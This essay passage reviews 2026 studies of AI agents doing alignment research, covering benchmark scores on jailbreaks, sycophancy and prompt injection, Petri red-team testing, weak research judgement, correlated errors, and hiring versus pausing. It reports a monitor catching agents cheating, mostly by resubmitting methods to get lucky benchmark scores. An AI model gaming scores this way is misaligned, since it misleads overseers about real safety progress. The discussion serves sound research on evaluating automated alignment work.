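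Price may matter more than the contest. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for experiments, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A developer could therefore run about 37 agents for the price of one person. This makes a low parallelization exponent less of a problem, if the agents can do the work at all.

Chen and colleagues found that agents did about as well choosing their own direction as starting from human proposals, with 30 runs of each. On jailbreaks, they also compared teams that started with no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ones, running each kind of team seven times. Five ideas made the search more varied at first, but that variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead. Different starting points had helped a great deal in the weak-to-strong study, but that finding came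 from one team of each kind on a different problem. The two results don't necessarily conflict, but more varied agents may not always do better.

Communication may have helped. On sycophancy, a team whose agents could read one another's results closed 23.3 per cent of the gap, compared with 17.1 per cent for a team whose agents couldn't. This is at most a hint, because Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once for this comparison, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than this. They used five agents in nearly all of the main experiments and never tested whether ten would have done better or one worse. They also didn't vary speed.

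In the one test with a less capable researcher, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker system can therefore do useful work on a stronger one when an automatic test identifies its successes. But no stronger researcher attempted the same job, so we can't tell how many copies of Sonnet 5 would match a stronger researcher.

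### What the benchmarks missed

These results all depend on the benchmarks. In one run on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the agents received scores from only one benchmark, and their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

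Using several benchmarks gave better results, but a longer search still had limited value outside them. Chen and colleagues tested four methods from different places in the rankings with Petri, a program that holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 2.5, and the winner to 2.1. For deception, the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method. More agents would probably have found methods with higher benchmark scores, but on this evidence the models might not have become much safer. Four methods on each of two problems are too few to be sure, and perhaps these small models couldn't have become much safer anyway.

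A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to the benchmark to try for a higher score by chance. A larger team can make more submissions, which gives it more chances to get a high score by luck.

Harder alignment problems would also slow the agents down. An agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an AI system has been working on a task for days. If each experiment took two days, an agent could complete only one in the same 48 hours, and a thousand agents could complete a thousand without any of them learning from another's result. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

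### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running language models, and a separate budget for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result.

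One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training examples. Only the first is close to alignment research. The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty machines and surveyed the literature without help, even though nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

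The agents lacked judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. They also received an extra day after reporting that their papers were not good enough, but it didn't make either paper good enough. Lack of time doesn't seem to have been their main problem, so making them faster might only have produced the same poor papers sooner.

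Larger numbers would help only if somebody could recognise the occasional good paper. The automated reviewers never accepted the agents' drafts in their own review process, and they found many of the same faults as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the reviewers can recognise quality, because they may reject everything. A useful next test would give them a mix of good and bad papers. If they could pick out the good ones, a developer could run the same question a thousand times and read only the best few results.

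Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and saw similar failures, but they didn't systematically compare stronger and weaker agents or vary the number of independent attempts or the agents' speed. None of the three studies isolates the effect of speed, so they can't establish how many ordinary researchers would replace a fast one. They do suggest that, with the models of mid-2026, large amounts of parallel work were already useful on alignment problems with a good scoring metric and much less useful on open questions.

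### When a thousand results share a mistake

If agents eventually produce good papers on open questions too, someone will still have to combine the results into a judgement about whether a new AI system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this step could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research.

They are concerned that errors in different pieces of research are often related. For example, suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, each with a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 2 per cent. Adding a thousand more tests that make the same assumption wouldn't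 bring that chance below 2 per cent.

Human researchers also share assumptions, because they read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI researchers, because copies of a model have the same training. Developers also train these models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. These shared errors are harder to find in a larger body of research.

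This is a serious problem for the idea that having many researchers can make up for each one being weaker. Comparing the work of a thousand weaker researchers will expose many of their mistakes if those mistakes differ, but if they all make the same mistake, their agreement only makes everyone more confident in the wrong result. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how correlated AI researchers' errors are. Developers could start to measure this by giving different models research tasks with known answers and counting how often they fail in the same way.

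Science normally corrects shared mistakes over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 gave strong evidence against it, and Einstein's theory of special relativity made it unnecessary in 1905. More physicists might have shortened those 18 years, but some of the time was spent finding a new way to think about the problem. Bowkis and colleagues note that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, since they might discover it only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

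### More people or more time

People who want more alignment research before the deadline can add parallel labour by hiring, or try to gain serial time by slowing development of the most capable AI systems.

Suppose the field has 600 people and the deadline is five years away. Doubling the field immediately would add 3,000 researcher-years, while delaying the deadline by two years would add only 1,200. At a parallelization exponent of 0.75, the doubled field would do as much in five years as the present field would in 8.4. Hiring is then better than the delay, which gives the present field seven years. At an exponent of 0.4, the doubled field would do only 6.6 years' worth of work, so the delay is slightly better. The two options are equal at an exponent of about 0.49. The calculation is generous to hiring because it assumes that the field doubles immediately and that newcomers are productive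 from the start, whereas the last doubling took three years and newcomers need training.

The power law also leaves out the case that worries Soares. If the critical path takes six years, no amount of hiring can complete it in five, but a two-year delay extends the deadline to seven and leaves a year to spare. Without knowing how long the path is, it makes sense to want some extra hiring and some delay.

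In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly argued for slowing development of the most advanced AI to gain an extra year or two. A year or two is too short for Soares's change of generations, and much shorter than the physicists needed to give up the aether. It would be long enough for many rounds of experiments that each take weeks, for people to check work that AI systems have already produced, and for new researchers to finish their training.

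A common objection is that a delay is very hard to arrange. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and the deadline hardly moves. Companies and governments would need an agreement they could verify, and each would have a reason to break it. Carlsmith supports restraint but worries that a large amount of it, such as a sustained global pause, would be difficult to achieve. The difficulty is a good reason not to rely on a long delay, but it doesn't mean a delay would be useless if people could get one.

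Slowing AI development could also slow alignment research. The agents that trained safer models in August 2026 were recent products of capabilities research. Carlsmith observes that advances in AI have let researchers test ideas about deception and supervision that were once purely theoretical. Pausing too early might leave researchers with years to think about systems they couldn't yet study. Developers can partly avoid this by pausing later and using their best existing systems for safety research while they hold back the next ones. The pause would then add serial time when there was plenty of AI labour to use it.

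Another objection to a pause is that if it limits training but companies keep buying chips, the first systems after the pause could be much more capable than the last ones before it, and methods developed on the older systems might not transfer. A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. If more capable systems would speed up the discovery of medical treatments, some people would die whom earlier treatments could have saved. How much weight to give this depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay of a year or two would reduce the risk. The studies of automated alignment research don't estimate either.
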